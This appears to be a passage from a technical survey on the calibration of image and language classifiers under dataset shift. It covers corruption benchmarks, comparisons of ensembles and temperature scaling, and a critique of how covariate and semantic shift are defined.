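Suppose a classifier's average confidence falls from 95% on clear photographs to 80% on blurred ones. If it labels 80% of the blurred photographs correctly, its confidence has fallen by the right amount. If it labels only 50% correctly, it is badly overconfident. A tester can tell these cases apart because the blurred photographs keep their original labels.

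No available label is correct for pictures of house numbers, so the tester can only check whether the classifier's confidence falls or its entropy rises. A classifier that is unsure about every input would look ideal on this test.

Ovadia and colleagues also had reason to prefer distorted images to ordinary test images, because adjusting a network's confidence after training works well on data like the training data but can fail under even a mild shift. A comparison without shift would therefore make weak methods look good.

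Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) argue in *What classifiers know what they don't?* that handcrafted distortions such as noise and blur reveal little about uncertainty in the real world. For their own benchmark, they train classifiers on 266 ImageNet classes and hold back 266 visually different ones. The held-back photographs are realistic, but they bring back the earlier difficulty, since one can check whether a classifier is more uncertain about them but not whether it is uncertain by the right amount.

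### How the corruption sets are built

Most tests on shifted images use the sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 programs that each imitate a common fault and applied them to ImageNet's validation images:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
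| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the same photographs, each at five strengths, which gives 75 altered versions. Gaussian noise imitates the effect of poor light, for example, and impulse noise imitates errors in stored bits. Some corruptions also vary between images, so no two photographs have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption per group and made a smaller set, CIFAR-10-C, in the same way. They ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the test is meant to measure performance on distortions that a network was not trained on.

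Their score for a corruption c adds up a network's error rates E at the five strengths s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its average corruption score was 77%, against 100% for AlexNet, so it also did better on corrupted images. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error to isolate the damage done by corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer network did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. The same problem arises when researchers measure calibration.

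### The comparison of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only error rates. Ovadia and colleagues measured confidence as well. They applied 16 of the corruption types at all five strengths, which gave 80 shifted versions each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts.

For a task without images, they used 37 million records of online advertisements, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and predicted whether the user clicked. They shifted these records by giving each categorical feature a fixed probability of being replaced by a random value. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

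The text task instead tested semantic shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten groups and used posts from ten other groups as the "shifted" data. None of the ten labels is correct for those posts, although they describe this as a milder shift than text from an unrelated source.

They compared seven ways to obtain probabilities. The simplest was the softmax output of an ordinary network. Temperature scaling divides that network's logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to make the labels of held-out, unshifted data as probable as possible. A higher temperature lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class.

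The deep ensemble consisted of ten networks that started from different random parameters and were trained separately. Dropout uses one network but switches off a random selection of its units, and averages the predictions over many selections. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) is an approximate Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The last two methods were versions of dropout and SVI that required less computation because they introduced randomness only in the last layer.

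The table gives expected calibration errors (ECE) from the paper's appendix. The median and upper quartile are across all shifted versions of a dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
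| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well when the shift was mild. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but higher at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). Temperature scaling fits a single constant to clean images, so it can't adapt when accuracy falls faster than confidence. On the advertising data, it did worse than the unscaled network.

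Ensembles had the lowest median Brier score on all three datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10 the median was 0.299, compared with 0.425 for the ordinary network, and on ImageNet it was 0.667 compared with 0.733. (The paper defines the score as an average over the classes, but these figures must be sums, because an average over ten classes can't exceed 0.2.) Ensembles led less consistently in ECE, where dropout had a slightly lower median on CIFAR-10 and a clearly lower one on the advertising data.

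A lower ECE didn't always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the ordinary network's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754. About 25% of the advertising records were clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give a Brier score of about 0.375. The ordinary network's median was worse than that, at 0.385, and even the ensemble's was only slightly better, at 0.366.

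Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five networks gave most of the benefit. They also doubled the number of filters in single networks to check whether ensembles did better simply because they were larger. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong shift.

The ranking of methods on handwritten digits did not hold on other datasets. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. It did worse than ensembles and dropout on CIFAR-10 and failed on the advertising data, and the researchers had trouble getting it to work on ImageNet at all. A method that looks best on a small, easy dataset may therefore not be worth choosing for a larger one.

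When the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on new classes, using images of house numbers, temperature scaling had the highest entropy of all the methods, even though it was poorly calibrated on strongly corrupted images. Someone who looked only at the house-number results might have preferred it to an ensemble.

### Newer image models

The finding that calibration worsens with shift no longer holds for every network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three older image classifiers with three newer ones, which had far more pretraining than most of the older ones. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038.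 As corruption got stronger, the newer networks became less accurate, but their ECE fell.

This can happen even if corruption lowers confidence too little. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clean images, and 70% accuracy and 66% confidence on corrupted ones. Accuracy has fallen by 16 points and confidence by only 11, but the gap between them has shrunk from 9 points to 4. The gap shrinks because the network was underconfident on clean images, so the usual drift towards overconfidence brings its confidence closer to its accuracy.

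Hekler and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. But when they retrained some of these networks to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose with classification error for all of them, including ConvNeXt. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the networks' design.

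Satellite images give a less encouraging result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into features, by keeping each encoder fixed and training a linear classifier on its features. Every encoder got worse as simulated cloud and other corruptions grew stronger. Pretraining on satellite or aerial images made overconfidence under shift worse. On two colour-photograph datasets, encoders pretrained on such images had an average ECE of 0.023 on clean images, compared with 0.024 for general-purpose encoders. At the third level of cloud, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25.

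Lehmann and colleagues also found that by that level, an encoder's rank on clean images did little to predict its rank on corrupted ones. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that good calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) had more hopeful results from 180 ImageNet classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The families of networks with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on clean photographs also had the best combination on several natural shifts, including artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes. Part of the disagreement arises because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods applied to the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared kinds of network. This difference can't explain the satellite results, so it seems safer not to rely on clean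 rankings in a new field.

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers than in most earlier networks as corruption increased, and that larger models kept their calibration better under shift. They also tested CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. It was well calibrated for its accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. Later work on such image-text models reports fairly small calibration errors under natural shift. In *M-PFT* (2026), the average ECE over four shifted versions of ImageNet was 3.9% for an untuned model, 3.0% after standard text-prompt tuning, and 2.0% with the paper's own tuning method.

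These good results may partly reflect an easier test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models pretrained on photographs from the web have already seen blur, noise and JPEG artifacts. They easily found examples of the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a very large web collection. They created six distortions of their own, which include replacing parts of a picture with a mosaic of other pictures and covering it with stickers. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new set. Models with similar, high scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new set. The study measured accuracy but not calibration, so it doesn't show whether large pretrained models stay calibrated on distortions that are new to them.

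The older sets are still in use. *TrustMix* (2026) fits calibration methods on clean images and tests them on CIFAR and ImageNet at the highest corruption strength. Its method had the lowest ECE, or tied for the lowest, in every case. The gains were less consistent in negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports only ECE on the corrupted CIFAR sets, where its method beats most others, but the 2019 dropout results show why ECE should be reported with a proper scoring rule.

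### Temperature scaling and ensembles on natural shifts

Performance on artificial corruptions may not predict performance under natural shifts, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), training 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Two of the tasks come from WILDS, a collection of such datasets. One has photographs of wild animals from new locations, and the other has tissue slides with different stains. In four of the eight tasks, class frequencies also change, so these are not pure covariate shifts.

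The results for temperature scaling support the 2019 finding and add a simple improvement. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. This lowered calibration error under shift on all eight tasks, for networks trained from scratch, and did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. But it worsened calibration on unshifted images for several tasks, probably because the textures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image, shifted or not.

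Fitting the temperature on clean images alone can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 at corruption strength 4 and by 0.034 at strength 5. In the made-up example above, temperature scaling would raise the clean confidence from 77% to 86%, closing the gap there. If the confidence on corrupted images rose from 66% to 76%, the network would go from 4 points underconfident to 6 points overconfident. On natural shifts, scaling still helped the older vision transformer and ResNet, which didn't start out underconfident.

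The advantage of ensembles has held up better. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged groups of three models and found lower calibration error under shift than for single models, whichever calibration method they used. Ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones did best. Calibrating each member before averaging gave lower errors on shifted images than calibrating the average, but higher errors on unshifted ones. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, in contrast to single models.

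Lehmann and colleagues found that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could restore the calibration lost on satellite images. Their ensemble members shared one fixed encoder, so their predictions could differ little on cloudy images. This design resembles the last-layer methods of 2019, which often did no better than an ordinary network. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

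### Calibration that comes from accuracy

Lower calibration error on shifted images doesn't show that a network has detected the shift. Suppose two networks both have an average confidence of 90% on blurred images and are overconfident at every confidence level, so that ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.10. The second network has half the calibration error because it is better at recognizing blurred objects, even though blur may have affected the confidence of both networks in the same way.

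Proper scores mix the two in another way, since they reward accuracy directly. Ovadia and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

We can apply this to the ten cat and dog predictions from the first section by treating "the answer is correct" as the event to predict. The classifier was right 70% of the time, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. Accuracy was 80% in one group and 60% in the other, each 10 points from the average, so resolution is 0.01. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.005. The total is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205, as before, and only the last term, 0.005, is miscalibration. On the advertising data, most of the damage from shift was to reliability. Ensembles lost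 resolution faster than other methods but stayed more reliable over most of the range.

The split isolates calibration, but reliability can still improve just because accuracy has risen, as with the two networks above. To deal with this, Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score from its classification error, and compared how far each model lay from the line:

$$r_i = y_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i)$$

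Here x_i is the classification error of model i and y_i is its Brier score or negative log-likelihood. A negative r_i means the model scores better than its accuracy alone would predict. They also applied temperature scaling to all models to remove differences due to general over- or underconfidence on clean images. They then looked for models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated under shift, but network families still differed. Vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, another pretrained family, at the same accuracy.

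ECE needs particular care in such comparisons because its estimate is biased by an amount that depends on accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in a bin of 50 images, chance alone will make its measured accuracy differ from its confidence by about 4.5 percentage points on average. At a true accuracy of 99%, the average difference is only about 1 point. The bias is larger when bins contain fewer images. Among the BiT models, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depending only on the number of bins.

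Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, applied similar reasoning to ensembles. They plotted the performance of 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models on ordinary test images against their performance on shifted ones. The single models followed a clear trend for accuracy and for proper scores. Ensembles of four networks followed the same trend, so an ensemble did as well on shifted images as expected of a single model with the same performance on ordinary images. The same was true of calibration, which they measured with a squared version of ECE because standard ECE on ordinary images barely predicted ECE on shifted ones.

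For example, an ensemble of four 18-layer networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. Their improvements over a single small network were also on largely the same images. The wider networks of 2019 didn't match the ensembles, possibly because doubling a network's width need not bring it up to an ensemble's performance on clean images. Abe and colleagues compared models that already performed equally well on clean images.

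Abe and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for why ensembles cope with shift, that their members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The members did disagree more on shifted images. But each member was also less certain on those images, and when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary ones. The 2019 result that ensembles do well under shift still holds, and ensembles remain a simple way to improve a network, but the evidence doesn't support treating their disagreement as a separate sign that an input is shifted.

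### Language models

Researchers now run similar tests on language models by fitting or training a model's confidence on one set of questions and testing it on another. The shift is relative to the questions used for fitting, since the pretraining text may cover both sets. Language models are often overconfident even without a deliberate shift. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average.

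Some calibration methods transfer to shifted inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. On two other question sets, one covering difficult science, its models had lower ECE and Brier scores than the alternatives at both model sizes tested. Other methods trained on the same problems were sometimes slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but were less well calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from whether a model's sampled answers agree, so it doesn't need to know the correct answers. When the language of the questions changed between calibration and testing, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities.

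Calibration methods that worked on earlier models don't always work on later ones. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower than those of simpler models on text from new domains. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, helped there. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested models on open questions from a different collection than the one they were trained on. Label smoothing failed completely in this test, with a calibration error of up to 1.0, the worst possible. The two studies used different tasks and calibration measures, so they don't contradict each other, but success on a multiple-choice task is weak evidence about free-form answers.

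*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset* (2021) found that temperature scaling stayed useful as the text of everyday conversations was gradually altered, unlike in the 2019 image tests. Ensembles again did best overall.

### Recalibrating without labels for the shifted inputs

With labelled examples of the shifted inputs, one could simply fit a new temperature to them. Without such labels, the weighting identity from the section on reweighting offers a substitute. The analyst keeps the labelled, unshifted examples and chooses the temperature T that minimizes

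$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log p_T(y_i|x_i)\bigr]$$

where w(x) is the importance weight and p_T is the classifier's probability after scaling. Under covariate shift with shared support, this estimates the loss on the shifted inputs. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) tested the idea on four partly artificial datasets for which the true weights were known. The ECE after weighted scaling was between 0.005 and 0.030. Fitting the temperature to labelled target data gave between 0.005 and 0.029, so the missing labels cost almost nothing.

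In practice the weights have to be estimated. CPCS and TransCal, two methods described in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), estimate them from unlabelled old and new inputs. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), which introduced CPCS, also adapts the classifier's features to try to make labels transferable from the old inputs to the new ones.

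Fitting one temperature takes far less data than training a network, but uneven weights still reduce the effective sample size. Corrupted photographs are a harder case. A set of clean photographs contains almost none that look heavily blurred, so reweighting it cannot produce an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on heavily blurred ones.

Even perfect weights can't add information that the confidence doesn't contain. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that on very difficult biomedical questions, a language model's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.5). The best a recalibration method could do then is give every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check.

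## Whether the standard test sets satisfy the assumption

Most tests of calibration on shifted images rely on alterations that preserve the label, such as blurring a photograph of a dog. Researchers usually describe the shift in these tests as covariate shift. However, covariate shift requires each input to have the same label probabilities in training and test, and an alteration can change those probabilities even when it preserves every label.

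### How the meaning loosened

Ovadia and colleagues used the term "covariate shift" for altered test inputs whose true label is still one of the classifier's classes, without mentioning p(y|x). Their "shifted" newsgroup posts don't fit even this looser description, because they belonged to new classes.

In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) repeat the formal definition from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, but then explain covariate shift as a change of style, such as added noise or a switch from photographs to cartoons. They contrast it with a change of meaning, such as from dogs to cats, which they call concept shift and most others call semantic shift. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they count corrupted CIFAR-10 images as covariate shift, the new classes of CIFAR-100 as concept shift, and images of house numbers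 as both.

Later papers often treat the two definitions as equivalent. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) calls covariate shift "label-preserving" and also defines it by equal p(y|x). It applies the term to corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, describes p(y|x) as "assumed stable" when the weather changes from clear to foggy.

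*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) applies the formal definition to corrupted inputs and to pairs of separate datasets, such as film reviews and customer reviews. The assumption of equal conditionals is doubtful for such a pair. For example, the review "very predictable" is probably negative for a film but may be positive for a kettle.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) departs further from the statistical meaning. It defines covariate shift as a property of a single image that has a covariate value found in no training image. The crowded clinic would have no covariate shift under this definition, because none of its patients was unusual.

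### What blur does to the right answer

Suppose an alteration T turns each image x into x′ = T(x) and keeps its label. The label probabilities for an altered image are then an average over all the originals that could have produced it:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y|x') = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[\,p_{\text{train}}(y|x)\;\big|\;T(x)=x'\,\bigr]$$

Covariate shift requires this to equal p_train(y|x′), the label probabilities for training images that *already* looked like x′. Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee that.

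Suppose a test set has 100 handwritten 3s and 100 handwritten 8s, all legible. Heavy blur then turns 40 of each into the same grey smudge. Each smudge keeps its label, but the right prediction for a smudge is now 50% for each digit. The best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, because even a perfect classifier can only guess on the 80 smudges.

If the training data contain no smudges, they don't determine p_train(y|x′), and the equality holds only because there is nothing to compare. A network that labels smudges as 8s with 99% confidence fits the training data as well as one that gives each of the two digits 50%. If the training data contain a few smudges, all of them 8s written by one careless person, the equality is false.

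Rotation can break the equality more plainly. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, while similar images in the training data have the label 9.

Some alterations lose no information. If we swap light and dark in every image, each negative corresponds to exactly one original, so the best achievable accuracy stays the same. Any loss of accuracy on the negatives therefore comes from the network, whereas some of the loss on smudged images is unavoidable. Accuracy on a corrupted test set doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Neither kind of alteration can raise the best achievable accuracy, but a true covariate shift can, for instance if the clinic starts turning feverish patients away.

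Blur can also be a true covariate shift. Suppose the training photographs include every level of blur c, and the level is visible in the photograph itself. Then

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y,c)\,p(y|c)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y',c)\,p(y'|c)}$$

The share of photographs at each level, p(c), has cancelled. If blurred photographs go from 1% of the total to 80%, p(y|x) stays the same, provided that blur still affects each class in the same way and each class is still as common at each level as it was. But a tester who follows the rule against training on the standard corruptions usually has no such photographs in the training data, so there is no training p(y|x) for them to compare with the test one. Models pretrained on web photographs may come closer to meeting the condition, because those photographs already include blur and JPEG artifacts.

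### Randomised features

Tables of data show the problem more clearly, because an altered entry can look exactly like an ordinary one. Suppose a feature x is 0 or 1, each half the time, with p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 and p(y=1|x=0) = 0.2. A program now replaces x with a coin flip in 75% of the records and leaves the labels alone. Both values are still equally common, so p(x) hasn't changed. But among records that show a 1, only a quarter are untouched, and in the rest the 1 carries no information about the label:

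$$p_{\text{test}}(y=1|x=1) = 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.575$$

Every label is preserved, yet this is concept shift in the sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, since p(y|x) has changed and p(x) has not.

A classifier that has learned the training probabilities exactly still has a confidence of 80%, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 57.5%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.295, while always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. Under covariate shift, this classifier would have stayed calibrated. Its overconfidence therefore isn't evidence that it learned p(y|x) badly, and no method could detect the change from the inputs alone.

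Ovadia and colleagues randomised the categorical features of their advertising records in much the same way. Their network first assigns each category to one of a fixed number of buckets, between 12 and 9,781 depending on the feature. A category name that never occurred in training can therefore share a bucket with categories that did.

The shift is more complicated with several features, because features that used to agree may now disagree. Suppose the binary feature appears in two identical columns and the program randomises each separately. The columns now disagree in 47% of the records, which never happened in training, so p(x) has changed as well. Where both columns are 1, the probability that y = 1 is 64% instead of 80%. The advertising test therefore probably mixes a change in p(x) with a change in p(y|x). As more features are randomised, the right prediction for most records moves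 towards the overall click rate of about 25%. A method can do well on heavily randomised records by keeping all its predictions near 25%, even if it doesn't detect that the records are unusual.

Similar changes happen in real records. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe a healthcare provider whose records showed 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, when the true figure was at least 75.7%, because many had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly, although nobody's health had changed.

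Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated, the records show half of these vaccinations, and 10% of vaccinated and 30% of unvaccinated patients test positive. Then 17% of patients without a recorded vaccination test positive. Completing the records raises this share to 30%, so p(y|x) changes. Zhou and colleagues show that such a change in the records is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

They also prove that it becomes covariate shift if the records indicate which entries are missing, as long as entries go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded features. In the coin-flip example, a column marking the replaced values would have the same effect, because the probability that y = 1 would be 0.8 for a genuine 1 and 0.5 for a replaced value in both training and test. But if no training record had a replaced value, the classifier would have no data to learn the 0.5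 from.

### Two scores for two kinds of shift

Tian and colleagues wanted to measure changes of style and changes of meaning separately. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over M classes and the classifier's prediction, which is small when the classifier is unsure. Writing the logits as l, this divergence lies between U − ln M and U, where

$$U = \max_j l_j - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i l_i$$

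Each logit is the product of the length of the feature vector f, the length of a class's weight vector w, and the cosine of the angle φ between them. The length of f is common to all the logits, so it factors out:

$$U = \underbrace{\|f\|}_{g}\;\underbrace{\Bigl(\max_j \|w_j\|\cos\phi_j - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i \|w_i\|\cos\phi_i\Bigr)}_{h}$$

They call g the covariate shift score and h the concept shift score. The intuition is that noise weakens the network's activations and shortens f, while an object from a new class produces an f that points less clearly towards any one known class. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, U is 1. Doubling the length of f doubles both g and U but does not change h.

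They also changed the network so that both scores would respond more strongly to shifts. Their method, Geometric ODIN, computes the logits as

$$l_i = \frac{\|f\| + \beta(f)}{\alpha(f)}\;\|w_i\|\cos\phi_i$$

where the network learns α, between 0 and 1, and β, which is positive. Training pushes the correct class's probability towards 1, and α and β can absorb much of that push, which leaves the length and angles of f freer to vary with the input. The detection scores ignore α and β. For calibration, the researchers freeze the rest of the network and refit these two functions on held-out clean images. This never changes the predicted class, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number.

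The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, maximum softmax probability | 0.889 | 0.706 | 0.937 |
| Geometric ODIN, g | 0.891 | 0.768 | 0.994 |
| Geometric ODIN, h | 0.913 | 0.738 | 0.984 |
| Geometric ODIN, U | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.995 |

As intended, g was better than h on corrupted images and worse on new classes. The combined score was the best of the four except when the researchers swapped the datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.807 for the ordinary network's maximum softmax probability.

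Tian and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how similar their class names are in meaning to those of CIFAR-10. The AUROC of U rose from 0.846 for the closest group, which includes pickup trucks and buses, to 0.951 for the most distant, which includes wardrobes and telephones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Geometric ODIN had an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.148 for the ordinary network and 0.107 after temperature scaling. Negative log-likelihood also improved, from 1.107 to 0.854, while accuracy stayed at about 70%.

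The method is useful for calibration, but the two scores don't separate the two shifts cleanly. In an ordinary network, h detected motion blur better than g at every strength, with an AUROC of 0.814 against 0.727 at the strongest. Even in Geometric ODIN, h was better than g at detecting one kind of noise at three of its five strengths. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the two shifts almost always occur together in images, because noise often makes an image's class more ambiguous. This is the problem with the smudges, and it means the corrupted images that Tian and colleagues use to represent covariate shift often show the other shift too.

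They describe g as depending only on the input and h as depending on the input and the class. A more basic difficulty is that the class in h is the one the network predicts, so both scores depend only on x once training is over. Neither uses the true label, so neither would change in the coin-flip example, where p(y|x) changed and p(x) did not.

### The usual formula for semantic shift

OOD papers often define semantic shift as the mirror image of covariate shift:

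$$p_{\text{train}}(y|x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y|x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x) \approx p_{\text{test}}(x)$$

Tian and colleagues use this version because, in images, p(y|x) rarely changes while p(x) stays exactly the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) first states it with exact equality. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximate form and applies it to new classes.

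New classes normally do change p(x). If a share π of the test images comes from new classes and the rest are distributed as in training, then

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{train}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

The test density p(x) equals p_train(x) only if the new images are distributed exactly like the familiar ones, in which case no detector could do better than chance. If the share of new images a detector flags exceeds the share of familiar images it flags by at most d at every threshold, its AUROC is at most ½ + d − d²/2. Tian and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 gave an AUROC of 0.923, which requires d to be at least 0.61. The two shares therefore differed by at least 61 percentage points at some threshold, so the two input distributions were far apart.

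Tian and colleagues defend the formula by taking p(x) to be the distribution of single pixel values, which is similar for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They note that shuffling an image's pixels destroys its meaning but keeps this distribution. However, x then means a pixel in one half of the formula and a whole image in the other. Two classes can have the same distribution of pixel values but no images in common. For example, if images had only two pixels, the known class could always be dark on the left and light on the right, and the new class the reverse. Half of the pixels would then be dark in both classes.

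The formula fits best when new and old classes look alike. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention violins and violas, which people can hardly tell apart unless they see the two side by side. If violas are a new class, p(x) may barely change even though the right label changes for many images. But the researchers removed such classes from their dataset because people would mislabel them. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that are visibly different from ImageNet's, which makes p(x) change more.

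When the new images look nothing like the training images, introducing them even counts as covariate shift under Tasche's measure-theoretic definition, because a single rule can then fit both the training and test data.

Other definitions avoid these problems. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky define semantic shift as the presence of test labels that never occur in training, and they place no condition on p(x). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that a change in p(y) naturally changes p(x), and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* allows p(x) to change or stay the same.

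Even a definition based on labels depends on which labels were chosen. A cat is a new class to a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles, but if the same training images were labelled "animal" and "vehicle", the cat would be an unfamiliar kind of animal, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky would call a covariate shift. Anthony and colleagues count ink on skin as covariate shift, because the labels are "malignant" and "benign", but ink on metal nuts as semantic shift, because it is a new kind of defect. If doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, however, the ink on skin is also evidence about the label.

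### What the looser usage is good for

The looser usage marks a difference that matters in practice. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather, which should still recognise a car in snow but shouldn't assign a deer to one of its known classes if it has never learned about deer.

Wang and colleagues later give a definition that suits this purpose better than their formula. They separate the attributes that determine an image's category from those that can vary without changing it, and define covariate shift as a change in how common the second kind are. They also argue that networks should react differently to changes in the two kinds, because training makes a classifier sensitive to the first and insensitive to the second. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) similarly defines semantic and covariate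 shift by the corresponding features of an image. Neither definition requires p(y|x) to stay the same. The term "style shift", used in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025), would avoid confusion with the statistical assumption.

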